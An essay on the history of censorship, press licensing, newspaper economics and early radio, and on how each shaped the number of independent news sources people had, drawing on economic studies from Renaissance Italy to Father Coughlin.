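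The figures of 52 and 29 are estimates. The data show only how many authors the Church censored, and the model estimates the number of nonconforming authors by assuming that censors caught the same fraction of them throughout. If 5 percent of scholars had censored works and censors caught 18 percent of nonconforming scholars, then about 28 percent of scholars were nonconforming. But if censors had begun to catch a smaller fraction, the same 5 percent would imply more nonconformity.

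The model's best-known result is that average log publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43 percent higher without censorship. Because this is a log scale, the increase from 4.2 to 6.0 means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar, not 43 percent more. About half of the loss comes from censors making books unavailable to later scholars, and the other half from talent moving to safe subjects. Italy's economic decline accounts for much less, since average log publications would have been only 12 percent higher if income per person had not fallen. Under different assumptions, including about how strictly censors worked in different periods, the estimated effect of censorship ranged from 27 to 59 percent.

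The decline in Italian publishing is well documented, and censorship plausibly caused a substantial part of it, but the exact size of its effect depends on the model. The two economists also test the model on Great Britain, where it tracks the rise in publications fairly well with censorship set to zero. Assuming no censorship is awkward, because English law required printers to get a license for much of the period.

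### The Stationers' Company

London's scribes, bookbinders and booksellers had shared a guild since 1403. In 1557 Queen Mary, a Catholic, gave the guild, known as the Company of Stationers, a royal charter under which only its members and holders of a royal grant could print in England. A member who wanted to publish a book needed permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register. After that, no other member could print it. The Company fined offenders, including Robert Caley, who paid four shillings in December 1557 for printing a book without permission. The right to a registered title never expired, and authors could not hold it because they were not members.

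*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) collects reasons to doubt that the charter's purpose was to stop seditious and heretical books, as its preamble claims and many historians have believed. When the Protestant Elizabeth came to the throne, she confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that nobody took the preamble very seriously. Stationers entered about 1,600 titles in the register up to 1571, but only about fifty entries record a license from a church official. The Crown mostly dealt with dangerous books one at a time, through proclamations and treason laws. A statute of 1581 set the death penalty for printing seditious attacks on the queen.

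The monopoly was much more effective at making money. By 1577 about ten stationers held royal privileges over the most profitable books, and some 175 people in the trade complained of being shut out. One man controlled Bibles and all official documents, another law books, and a third the ABC and Catechism, from which children learned to read. Francis Flower, who had no connection with printing, rented out his privilege over the standard Latin grammar for £100 a year. John Wolfe led a revolt by printing protected books, insisting that anyone could print any lawful book. He went to prison in 1582 and then admitted his error, and the Company gave him membership and a share in the ABC.

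In May 1586 the leading stationers petitioned the queen's council to uphold their privileges. They argued that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, whereas officials could watch a few known men. The following month the Star Chamber, a royal court, issued a decree that gave them most of what they wanted. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* explains that printers had to register every press with the Stationers' Company, and that nobody could set one up outside London except at Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody could add a new press until deaths and closures had reduced the number of existing ones. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London had to approve each book before publication. The Company's wardens could seize an offender's equipment and have it melted, sawn up or battered at a smith's forge.

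As a result, nearly all legal printing took place in one city and was controlled by a few dozen people who had a lot to lose. It is hard to say how much this suppressed. The historian Cyndia Clegg estimates that officials tried to suppress fewer than 1 percent of the books printed between 1603 and 1625. Either officials were fairly relaxed, or printers had learned to refuse manuscripts that would get them into trouble. As in Italy, the count leaves out books that nobody dared to write.

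The system depended on political power, and it collapsed in 1641 when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in its quarrel with Charles I. The Stationers soon asked Parliament for new controls. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the old rules, though it moved much of the policing from the Company to a government official, the Surveyor of the Press. Roger L'Estrange, who held the post for 25 years, thought he needed to watch the printers and booksellers themselves.

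The Act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685, and expired for good in 1695. The House of Commons complained mostly about restraint of trade, and added that the Act had not worked. Freedom of speech had little to do with its expiry. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* traces the Commons' objections to the philosopher John Locke and his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Locke did mention the liberty to print, but he mostly attacked the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly on the Latin classics gave scholars bad editions at high prices.

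Many members still wanted some form of censorship. On the day the Commons refused to renew the Act, it appointed a committee to draft a replacement, which would have kept licensing for books on religion, law and politics. But the new bill did not protect the Stationers' rights in their titles, so they lobbied against it. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, considers this the main reason it failed. The booksellers had supported licensing as long as it protected their property. Over the next ten years Parliament considered a dozen schemes for regulating the press and passed only one, against blasphemy.

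After licensing ended, the government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, and it later taxed newspapers. But printers no longer needed permission before publishing. UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* notes that they could also now set up outside London, in towns such as Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury. The historian Thomas Macaulay later wrote that the end of licensing did more for civilization than Magna Carta. Gardner's *Liberty, Licence and Leveson* recounts that he was puzzled that hardly anyone had noticed at the time.

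### State churches, schools and a common language

Censorship could remove books, but Protestant rulers who had rejected the pope also had to decide what their subjects would learn instead. City councils and princes issued church ordinances, laws that typically covered worship, schooling and poor relief. Pastors taught from a printed catechism, a short set of questions and answers that children learned by heart. With a printer, a prince could make every parish use identical wording within a few months, which a bishop in 1450 had no practical way to do.

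Luther wanted schools for the same purpose, and in 1524 he published an appeal to Germany's city councils to found them. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, counted the schools that taught in German in the empire's printing cities. The number rose from 35 in 1517 to 172 in 1600. It grew much more in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones, although the two groups had followed the same trend before the Reformation. Far more people learned to read, and in many towns they learned in a school that the council or prince had founded, from books that the official church approved.

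Print also changed the language people read. Before the Reformation, scholars, lawyers and officials worked mostly in Latin, which perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the population could read, and only a third of the works printed in the empire were in a spoken language such as German. German was a collection of dialects. Luther and his colleagues deliberately wrote in a form that people in different regions could follow, and other authors and printers copied it. Binzel and colleagues found that Protestant cities whose dialect was close to Wittenberg's increased their German printing more than those with distant dialects, as one would expect if the lack of a common written language had held printers back. The process was slow. Latin works outnumbered works in spoken languages again for a time in the late sixteenth century, and the first comprehensive German dictionary only appeared in 1852.

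A common written language helped governments because officials could send one text to every district and expect people to understand it. From 1521, Emperor Charles V used public posters in the Low Countries to announce which books were banned. In England, the queen's printer produced official documents and a single patent covered books of common law, so lawyers in different counties could work from the same editions. It is hard to measure how much this strengthened governments, because armies and tax offices were growing at the same time.

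The new written languages lowered barriers between readers within Germany, where a Bavarian and a Saxon could now read the same German book. But as publishers gave up Latin, which educated people in Kraków and Lisbon had once shared, readers increasingly depended on what was available in their own language.

### One authority or several

Whether all this centralized epistemic authority depends on whether we look at all of Germany or at one family. Germany had more official churches than before Luther, but a family that stayed in one town might still hear only one, and a few foreign books would barely raise its effective number of sources. If the family got nine-tenths of its reading from its own territory and split the rest equally among four others, each with a different church, that number would be only about 1.2.

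Something like this happened in much of Europe. Several regional monopolies replaced a single large one, and some of them used schools, catechisms and the press to reach further into daily life than the medieval Church had. The exceptions were places where rulers were weak or tolerated more than one church.

But the calculation probably understates what a few foreign books could do. Eisenstein's argument about scholars comparing texts requires only two books that disagree, and no ruler controlled the presses across the border. English Catholics published a translation of the New Testament at Rheims in France in 1582, and Elizabeth's government treated it as a serious attack. The Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi wanted to publish a hostile history of the Council of Trent, which had ordered the revision of the Index. No printer in Italy could safely print it, so it came out in London in 1619 under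 a false name.

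## Newspapers, rising start-up costs and shared news wires

After English press licensing ended in 1695, British governments could still make news expensive by charging a stamp duty on every copy of a newspaper and taxing paper and advertisements. *Power Without Responsibility* (Curran and Seaton, 1981) puts the rise in the stamp duty between 1789 and 1815 at 266 percent. From 1819 publishers of weekly papers also had to post a bond of £200 to £300. Officially this guaranteed that they could pay libel fines, but the minister Lord Castlereagh told the Commons that people who ran newspapers should be "men of some respectability and property".

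Libel trials had proved a poor alternative to a newspaper tax. Juries often refused to convict, and when the government prosecuted the editor of *The Republican* in 1819, his circulation rose by more than half. A tax didn't require a jury's verdict, and it meant that most workers couldn't afford to read newspapers and few radicals could afford to own one.

### The unstamped press

In the early 1830s some radical publishers stopped paying the stamp duty on newspapers. Most of their papers sold for a penny. A hand press cost as little as £10, printers could hire type by the hour, and readers sent in much of the news for free. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, one of the leading illegal papers, covered its costs once it sold 2,500 copies. The authorities brought at least 1,130 cases against sellers in London alone between 1830 and 1836, and the publishers ran a fund for the families of those who went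 to prison. By 1836 London's unstamped papers had at least two million readers, and the government estimated that they outsold the legal press.

That year the government cut the stamp duty by three-quarters, to a penny, which made evasion less profitable. It also increased the penalties and gave officials stronger powers of search. The illegal papers had disappeared by 1837. Their legal successors cost fourpence or fivepence, so workers pooled their money to buy them, read them aloud, and threatened to boycott taverns that did not take them. The most successful was the *Northern Star*, a Leeds weekly that supported Chartism, the mass movement for working men's right to vote. It could break even at about 6,200 copies a week, and it made an estimated £13,000 in 1839, nearly all of it from sales.

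Parliament abolished the tax on advertisements in 1853, the stamp duty in 1855, the tax on paper in 1861 and the bonds in 1869. Many of the campaigners for repeal hoped that a cheap press would make workers less radical. Thomas Milner-Gibson, who led the campaign, wanted cheap papers in the hands of "men of good moral character, of respectability, and of capital". Francis Place, an earlier campaigner, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would not have had a single trade union if repeal had come some years sooner.

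### What it cost to start a paper

James Curran, who wrote the book's chapters on the press, argues that the campaigners got what they wanted. Publishers halved the usual price of a popular paper in the 1850s and again in the 1860s. Sales grew, and to keep up, publishers bought rotary presses and later typesetting machines, and hired much larger staffs. With higher costs and a lower price, a new paper had to sell far more copies to break even, and its owner had to cover the losses until then. The table gives some of the sums Curran cites.

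| Paper | Date | Cost of starting or establishing it |
|---|---|---|
| *Northern Star*, weekly | 1837 | £690 |
| A London daily (advice to Disraeli) | 1855 | about £20,000 |
| A London morning paper (W. H. Smith's estimate) | 1867 | about £50,000 |
| *Daily Chronicle* | 1870s | £150,000, after a purchase price of £30,000 |
| *Tribune*, daily | 1906–08 | about £300,000 |
| *Sunday Express*, weekly | from 1918 | over £2 million |

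The first figure is too low. Epstein, in *Feargus O'Connor and the Northern Star*, explains that £690 was what supporters paid for shares, and thinks it was almost certainly not enough to launch the paper. O'Connor, the owner, said in 1838 that he had spent well over £1,000, and in 1845 that the machinery alone had cost £2,340. He had reason to exaggerate, because rivals were accusing him of living off the movement's money. But even if the £2,340 is accurate, the *Sunday Express* cost more than 800 times as much. Prices had perhaps doubled in between, which explains little of the difference.

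The main obstacle for a new paper was lasting long enough to build a readership. It didn't need to buy a press, because it could pay an outside printer. The *Daily Herald*, a socialist paper, started as a daily in 1912 with £300. Hardy (2020), in *Economics*, writes that newspapers have high "first-copy" costs, meaning that reporters, editors and typesetting cost the same whether a paper sells one copy or a million. He cites a 1938 report that put the cost of establishing a popular national paper at £1 million or more a year for five years.

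### Readers whom advertisers did not want

By the end of the century popular papers sold for a halfpenny, less than they cost to produce, and advertisers made up the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy costs a penny to produce and sells for a halfpenny. A paper with prosperous readers gets three farthings (quarter-pennies) a copy from advertisers, so it makes a farthing on each sale. A paper with poor readers gets only one farthing a copy, so it loses a farthing on each sale, and doubling its circulation would double its losses.

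Wealthy radicals bought the London *Evening Echo* in 1901 and turned it into a socialist paper. Its circulation rose by 60 percent between 1902 and 1904, but it closed in 1905. George Lansbury, recalling the *Daily Herald* after the First World War, wrote, "The more copies we sold, the more money we lost." The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress took over the paper in 1922, after which it followed their leaders' line.

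Curran says that advertisers had acquired a licensing power over newspapers. Some did choose papers for their politics, and an 1856 advertising directory listed each paper's views to help them. But advertisers who didn't care about politics would have chosen much the same papers. One agent complained that year that some of the most widely read papers in the country were the worst to advertise in, because "their readers are not purchasers". Some radical papers survived by changing, as *Reynolds News* did. It began in 1850 as a militant Chartist weekly, then sought better-off readers and gradually became an ordinary Liberal paper.

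Most historians give a simpler explanation, which is that readers wanted something else. Chartism collapsed in the early 1850s, better-paid workers got the vote in 1867, and average real wages rose by an estimated 84 percent between 1850 and 1900. The historian Virginia Berridge adds that commercial Sunday papers were more entertaining. The *News of the World* ran sport and human-interest stories as well as politics, unlike the socialist weeklies, which mostly covered socialism.

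Curran replies that the timing is wrong. Radical papers were still strong in 1860, when the workers' movement was weak, and had dwindled by about 1910, when the movement was growing fast. In the 1918 election Labour won 22 percent of the vote without the unreserved support of any national daily or Sunday paper. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky cite his finding that nobody founded a local working-class daily between repeal and the end of the nineteenth century.

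This reply is only partly convincing, because people don't choose a newspaper the way they choose a party. A Labour voter could buy a Conservative paper for the racing results. Changing tastes probably explain much of the decline in the 1850s and 1860s. They don't explain why papers failed while their sales were rising, or why the *Daily Citizen*, a trade-union paper that came within 50,000 copies of the *Daily Express*, closed three years after its launch in 1912. Curran's account of costs and advertising explains those cases much better.

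Britain had far more newspapers after repeal, and far more people read them. The number of local dailies rose from two in 1850 to 196 in 1900. Annual sales rose from about six copies per person over 14 in 1850 to 182 in 1920. As access to news spread, ownership of the popular press passed to wealthy people. Many of the new local dailies belonged to colliery owners, bankers and manufacturers.

### From party papers to independent ones

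In the United States, advertising helped free newspapers from political patrons. Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, used his department's money to pay the editor of a paper that attacked his opponents. Later editors lived partly on government printing contracts and jobs such as postmaster. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) found in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* that the share of daily papers in America's largest cities that declared themselves independent rose from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920. The 1920 share is 40 percent if papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic" are not counted as independent.

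They explain the change with a model of a publisher who learns something damaging to his own party. If he prints the story, he attracts *C* extra readers. Each brings in *a* from advertisers and costs *c* to supply, so he earns *C* × (*a* − *c*). If he buries it, he keeps the party's favor. If that favor is worth $100 and each extra reader yields a cent of profit, he buries the story in a town where it would attract 1,000 extra readers, because printing it would earn only $10. In a city where it would attract 50,000, printing it would earn $500, so he prints it. Competition has a similar effect. A publisher with no rival keeps most of his readers whatever he leaves out, but if there is another paper in town, they can switch.

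Markets grew as the model requires. The real price of newsprint fell by about 80 percent between 1870 and 1910, and daily circulation in the cities Gentzkow and colleagues studied rose from 1.4 million in 1870 to 20.5 million in 1920. Independent papers also had a larger share of circulation in larger cities. From this pattern, Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in the independents' share. The tone of reporting changed too. In a collection of mostly small-town papers, the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about a thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

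A paper's claim to be independent is weak evidence about what it printed, though. Gentzkow and two other economists later found that when papers dropped a party label, their content did not change measurably. This matters most for the 1910s, when the independent share rose from 45 to 62 percent, mostly because existing papers changed their labels. Before 1910, most of the increase came from new papers that were independent from the start. Historians also disagree about when the break came. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* contrasts Michael McGerr, who thinks independent journalism was well established by the mid-1880s, with Richard Kaplan, who dates the break to 1896.

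The shift to independent papers also made it harder for readers to compare partisan accounts. In 1870, 65 percent of the large cities with a daily had both a Republican and a Democratic paper. By 1920, only 21 percent did. Many readers now had one account, presented as neutral, in place of two openly opposed ones.

### Why a second paper took the other side

Smaller places kept party papers for longer, so researchers can study how competition affected those papers. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied 1,910 American towns and cities that had between 3,000 and 100,000 people in 1924. Half had a daily paper, and 338 had more than one. They classified each paper by the party it had supported, even if it had since declared itself independent.

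Publishers tended to match their readers' politics. A 10-point rise in the Republican share of a market's vote was associated with a 23-point rise in the chance that an entering paper chose a Republican affiliation. Publishers also tried to differ from their competitors, as printers had done in sixteenth-century Germany. For a given electorate, each Republican paper already in town lowered the chance that the next would be Republican by 15 points. The publisher James Scripps said in 1879 that a town never had room for a second paper just like its first, although a Democratic paper could do well beside a Republican one.

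A town whose first paper was Republican probably had many Republican readers, which should have made its second paper more likely to be Republican too. To measure this effect without competition, Gentzkow and colleagues matched each town with one of similar size in the same state, 100 to 400 kilometers away. The two were close enough to have similar politics but too far apart for their papers to compete. The second paper in the matched town was Republican 64 percent of the time when the original town's first paper was Republican, and 31 percent when it was Democratic, a gap of 33 points. Within a single town, the figures were 51 and 48 percent, a gap of only 3 points. The most likely reason for the smaller gap is that publishers were trying to differ politically from their local rivals.

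The economists then built a model of readers, advertisers and publishers to estimate the total effect. In its simulations, 143 markets had both a Republican and a Democratic paper. When each publisher chose a party as if he would have no competitors, the number fell to 68. (The real number was 183, because the model produces too few towns with two papers.)

Readers would still have gained from more variety than the market supplied. A paper can be worth more to its readers than it costs to produce and still lose money, because the publisher has to charge everyone the same price. For example, a second paper might cost $9,000 a year to run in a town where 500 households would pay up to $16 for it and another 500 up to $6. Together they value it at $11,000, but the publisher would take in only $8,000 at a price of $16, or $6,000 at $6, so nobody starts the paper. In the simulations, a planner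 who ignored the political value of debate and wanted only the greatest total benefit to readers, advertisers and newspapers would have had both parties' papers in 175 markets without adding any papers, and in 1,370 if free to add them. Most of the added papers would need a subsidy. Models of this type also tend to exaggerate the benefits of variety, so 1,370 may be too high, though the direction of the result seems more reliable.

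Where both parties had a paper, competition let households choose between two accounts, but few read both. In the simulations, 22 percent of households lived in such a market, and about 3 percent took a paper from each side.

### One report under many mastheads

Rival papers could also share their news. Before the telegraph, a Boston editor might wait almost a week for news from Washington and a month for news from New Orleans. The first American telegraph line opened in 1844, but sending news by wire was expensive, so the major New York papers founded the Associated Press in 1848 to split the bill. If a dispatch cost $100 to gather and send, ten members could pay $10 each, while an outsider would have to pay the full $100 for the same news.

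The association's position became much stronger after 1866, when Western Union absorbed the two largest rival telegraph companies and controlled most of the country's lines. Under an alliance between the two organizations, Associated Press papers sent their news over Western Union's wires at favorable rates, and Western Union did not sell general news. A competing news service therefore had to buy transmission from its rival's partner. Anyone could still print a newspaper in Ohio, but most of its news from Washington or Europe came through the Associated Press and Western Union.

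The Associated Press further limited access to wire news by supplying it only to members, who could not pass it on to other papers and could usually keep a local competitor from joining. Membership was therefore valuable property, much like a printer's royal privilege in Elizabethan London. Papers without it had an alternative after 1907, when E. W. Scripps founded United Press, which sold news to any paper that would pay.

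The conflict reached the courts after Marshall Field started the *Chicago Sun* in 1941 and the Associated Press refused to admit it. The *Chicago Tribune*, a member, opposed the application. The federal government sued under antitrust law, and in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the association could not use its membership rules to protect members from competition. The Court relied on the public's need for "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources".

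The ruling made it easier to start a paper that could compete on national news. It did less to diversify that news, because it let more papers print the same report. The Associated Press already had more than 1,200 member newspapers. In a city with four equally popular dailies, three might print the Associated Press account of a speech in Washington while the fourth prints United Press's. The effective number of sources for that speech is then 1/(0.75² + 0.25²), or 1.6. It may be close to 4 for a downtown fire that each paper sent its own reporter to cover. A reader who finds the same facts in three papers may also think that three reporters have confirmed them. It is just as easy to make this mistake when competing AI models give similar answers.

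A shared wire limited what editors could know about distant events, but they still decided which dispatches to run and how prominently. When the Teapot Dome scandal, over corrupt leases of government oil fields, broke in the 1920s, the early stories were available to every paper. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin found that papers aligned with the governing Republicans still left out some of these stories.

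### The end of the two-paper town

Competition between American dailies peaked around 1900. The share of the large cities with three or more dailies fell from 65 percent in 1890 to 55 percent in 1920. Smaller places lost their second papers too. The journalism professor Raymond Nixon counted about 690 American cities with competing dailies in 1910 and only about 60 in 1960. Even in the best years, circulation was more concentrated than the number of titles suggests. The average concentration across the large cities was equivalent to having about 1.4 equally sized papers per city in 1870 and 1.7 in 1920.

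Cheap newsprint had helped new papers to start, but it probably also helped the largest ones outcompete the rest. As newsprint became cheaper, reporters and machinery made up a larger share of a publisher's costs, and a paper with more readers could spread those costs over more copies. If two rivals each spend $1,000 a day on their newsrooms, the one that sells 50,000 copies spends two cents a copy and the one that sells 25,000 spends four. The larger paper can use the savings to hire more reporters or cut its price. As it draws readers from the smaller one, advertisers who want to reach the whole town have less reason to pay for space in both.

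The same thing happened to local papers in Britain after the Second World War. Hardy notes that weaker evening papers closed wherever they had a local competitor, except in London, Glasgow and Belfast. Publishers launched twelve new evening papers between 1959 and 1970, all in towns that had none.

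## Radio, scarce frequencies and control of the transmitter

In 1920 Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, played phonograph records over an amateur station in his garage near Pittsburgh. Other hobbyists tuned in on homemade sets, and a department store began selling receivers to people who wanted to hear him. Westinghouse, which made radio equipment, opened its own station, KDKA, that November. By the end of 1922 more than 500 American stations were broadcasting. Newspapers, churches and electrical shops ran them, as did more than seventy colleges and schools, which aired lectures and crop prices. Kirkpatrick's *Sounds Local* describes early stations on which local citizens and clubs produced much of the programming as volunteers.

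By 1938, stations tied to a few national networks used more than 97 percent of the night-time broadcasting power in the United States, and Britain and Germany each had a single organization running all domestic broadcasting. In 1922, radio could have seemed likely to decentralize epistemic authority, because there were many stations and starting one cost far less than starting a daily newspaper.

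### Interference and the cost of one more listener

Unlike newspapers, radio stations can interfere with each other. A receiver that picks up two stations on the same frequency produces a whistle or a jumble of voices. After dark, the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves back to the ground hundreds of miles away, so even a weak station can spoil reception far beyond the area where anyone could follow its programs. In the 1920s American engineers could fit only about ninety usable channels into the broadcast band, so somebody had to decide who could use them. Governments, which already licensed ships' radios, took on this job.

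Broadcasters also had stronger reasons than publishers to grow. A newspaper has to print another copy for each new reader, but a station spends nothing extra when it gains a listener. Suppose an hour of music and comedy costs $1,000 to produce. A station with 10,000 listeners pays ten cents per listener, while a network with ten million pays a hundredth of a cent. The network can therefore afford much better performers, and the small station's listeners can hear them by turning a dial.

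Licensing was also easier to enforce for radio than it had been for print. Elizabeth I's officials had to search houses for hidden presses, whereas inspectors can find an illegal transmitter by tracing its signal whenever it operates. And listeners could not copy a broadcast and pass it on, as printers in Nuremberg and Basel had done with Luther's pamphlets.

### American licenses and networks

At first the US Department of Commerce put nearly all stations on one wavelength, so neighboring stations had to divide the broadcasting hours. In January 1922 it barred amateurs from broadcasting music or news. But in 1926 a federal court ruled that the department could not refuse licenses or hold stations to particular frequencies. More than 200 new stations opened over the following months. Other stations raised their power or moved to better frequencies, and in many cities listeners heard several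 programs at once.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission. The commission could license stations for up to three years if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The act forbade it to censor programs, but choosing the broadcasters gave it a great deal of influence over what people heard. When it reallocated frequencies in 1928, it reserved forty of the ninety channels to carry only one powerful station each at night. It preferred well-equipped stations with something for everybody, and it regarded stations that served one church, union or cause as "propaganda stations". The commission explained that there was no room for every school of thought to have "its mouthpiece in the ether".

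Colleges often had to share a channel with a commercial station and give up the evening hours, and they had to send lawyers to Washington to keep the hours they had left. The historian Robert McChesney counts about 95 college stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many in 1930. Some towns never got a station. Kirkpatrick gives the example of Jeannette and Greensburg, near Pittsburgh, whose residents had to listen to outside stations on which they had no voice.

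The networks developed on the powerful channels. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) started in 1926 and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) in 1927, and both leased telephone lines to send one program to stations across the country. By the end of 1938, 341 of the 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network. The rest were mostly small, so about half the stations had nearly all the night-time power. Between 1935 and 1939, WLW in Cincinnati had permission to broadcast at 500 kilowatts, ten times the limit for any other station.

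Interference made some allocation necessary, but not this particular one. Dozens of low-power stations could share a channel if they were far enough apart, so the commission could have used some of its forty clear channels for hundreds of local stations. The main argument against this was that rural listeners far from any town would have lost their evening programs, as indeed they would have. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase made a broader objection. He pointed out that land and paper are scarce too, and governments let people buy them instead of awarding them to whoever seems most deserving. An auction would have taken the choice of broadcasters away from officials, though it would have done little to help the colleges.

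### The BBC

British officials saw how crowded the American airwaves were and decided to license only one broadcaster. A group of radio manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and it became a public corporation under a royal charter in 1927. Listeners funded it through an annual license fee of ten shillings. The BBC therefore had no advertisers to please and no competitors, but ministers controlled its license to broadcast and until 1928 barred it from covering controversial subjects.

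The general strike of May 1926 tested the BBC's independence. Most newspapers stopped printing for several days, which left the BBC as the main source of national news. Winston Churchill wanted the government to take it over. John Reith, who ran the BBC, prevented that, and it reported statements by the unions as well as the government. But he refused to let the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, speak on the air after ministers objected. Reith wrote in his diary that the government could trust the BBC "not to be really impartial". In the 1930s, Churchill complained that the BBC kept him off the air when he disagreed with his party's leaders.

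The BBC was formally separate from the government but avoided offending it on the matters ministers cared about most. It faced some competition from abroad. From 1933 Radio Luxembourg broadcast popular music in English, and it did especially well on Sundays, when Reith offered mostly religion and serious talks. But Luxembourg's advertisers wanted to sell soap and breakfast food, and had little interest in putting MacDonald or Churchill on the air.

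### German radio before and after January 1933

German broadcasting began in 1923. Regional companies made the programs, but the Post Office owned the transmitters and soon held a controlling share in the companies. For several years the stations carried little politics. In the late 1920s, the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy of 1919–33, began to broadcast political news that favored its own side. It kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen gave most parties some airtime for that summer's election campaign. He also brought the stations fully under state ownership.

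When Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, he inherited this working system. Most stations carried his supporters' torchlight parade that night. Over the next five weeks they broadcast his campaign speeches, while his opponents got almost no airtime. In the election of March 5, the last in which other parties could compete, the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, measured the effects of the broadcasts before and after the change of control. They used an engineering model to predict signal strength in each place from the transmitters and the terrain in between. Signal strength is a good predictor of how many people listened, so they compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with stronger and weaker signals.

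While the Weimar government controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. In the campaign of early 1933, radio helped the Nazis instead. This reversal is the most convincing part of the study. The transmitters and hills had hardly changed, so if places with good reception had simply been more resistant to Nazism, radio should have appeared to hurt the party both times. However, the Nazis had more voters left to win where they had previously done badly, which could explain some of the reversal.

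Economists usually express such effects as a persuasion rate, which is the share of listeners a message persuaded, counting only those who would not otherwise have done what it urged. For the pro-government broadcasts before the election of September 1930, the rate was 36.8 percent, meaning that more than a third of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party did not. For Nazi propaganda in March 1933, it was only 9 or 10 percent.

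Radio's effects in 1930 and 1933 differed less in votes than these rates suggest. Suppose 35 of every 100 listeners in 1930 would have voted for an extremist party without the broadcasts. Persuading 36.8 percent of them changes about 13 votes. If 60 of every 100 listeners in 1933 would otherwise not have voted Nazi, persuading 9.8 percent of them changes about 6. Roughly one household in four had a licensed set in 1933, and if a quarter of voters heard the broadcasts, 6 votes per 100 listeners comes to about 1.5 percentage points nationwide. That may be too low, because more people listened than owned a set. But the Nazi share had risen by nearly 11 points since November, and the arrests and beatings of opponents, the banning of their newspapers and Hitler's new position as chancellor probably account for much more of the rise than radio does.

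Adena and her co-authors also found that radio helped the party enroll members as it consolidated the dictatorship, and later encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Although the regime by then controlled every transmitter in the country, the effect of anti-Semitic propaganda depended on the audience. It was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired in places with little such history.

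### Father Coughlin

In the United States, an outsider could get on the air if he could pay. Charles Coughlin, a Roman Catholic priest in suburban Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. CBS took his program in 1930 and dropped it a year later because he would not tone down his attacks on bankers. He then built his own network by buying time on individual stations, and it had 33 stations by 1936. In a later Gallup poll, 27.5 percent of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before that year's election. That would be about 30 million people, probably the largest regular audience of any radio speaker in the world.

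Coughlin had supported President Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 with the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin". By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and he helped to found a third party, the Union Party. This reversal helps researchers because 25 of his 33 stations had already carried him when he was praising the president, so he could not have chosen those 25 for their hostility to Roosevelt.

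The economist Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. Wang predicted the strength of the signal in 1,978 counties outside the South, then calculated how strong it would have been if the earth were perfectly smooth. This smooth-earth strength depends on the transmitter's power and its distance from the county. When it is held constant, the remaining differences in signal strength come mostly from hills and mountains between the transmitter and the county.

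In counties where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, a fairly typical difference between counties, Roosevelt's vote share was 2.4 percentage points lower. Most of those votes went to the Republican, Alf Landon. The loss was about 3.4 points in the most Catholic quarter of counties, where Coughlin's own party did gain votes. The signal did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and signals from NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin had no clear effect. When Wang included the South, where Coughlin had no stations, the estimate fell to 1.4 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

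The persuasion rate combines this with listening figures. A signal one standard deviation stronger increased regular listening by 12.1 percentage points. Wang predicts that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote in these counties without the broadcasts, so the rate is 2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707), or 28 percent. The margin of error runs from about 11 to 46 percent, and the listening figures depend on people remembering in 1938 what they had done before November 1936.

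The starting figure of 70.7 percent looks too high. Roosevelt won 58.4 percent. If about 30 percent of people listened regularly and 28 percent of his supporters among them deserted him, he lost about 6 points, or half the gap between those two figures. But starting from 64 or 65 percent raises the persuasion rate only to about 31 percent, so the main conclusion still holds. For comparison, Wang lists persuasion rates of 3 to 4 percent for nationalist Serbian radio heard in Croatia in 2007, and 65 percent for an independent Russian television channel in 1999.

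The effect was far too small to defeat Roosevelt in 1936, since a signal one standard deviation stronger in every state would have switched only New Hampshire against him. But he still did about 3 points worse in 1940 and 1944 in counties with the stronger signal, and the Democrats' disadvantage there took until 1972 to disappear. In the late 1930s Coughlin's broadcasts became openly anti-Semitic. Cities with a signal one standard deviation stronger were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund in 1940. In 1934 they had not been noticeably more likely to have a branch of an earlier pro-Nazi group, the Friends of New Germany.

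Coughlin may also have displaced other sources of news. In a Gallup poll of April 1939, people in states where his signal was one standard deviation stronger were 15 percentage points less likely to read a daily newspaper regularly and 30 points less likely to listen to news broadcasts. Gaps this large are hard to believe, and they come from comparing whole states. But if even part of the difference is real, some of his listeners had fewer sources of news than before.

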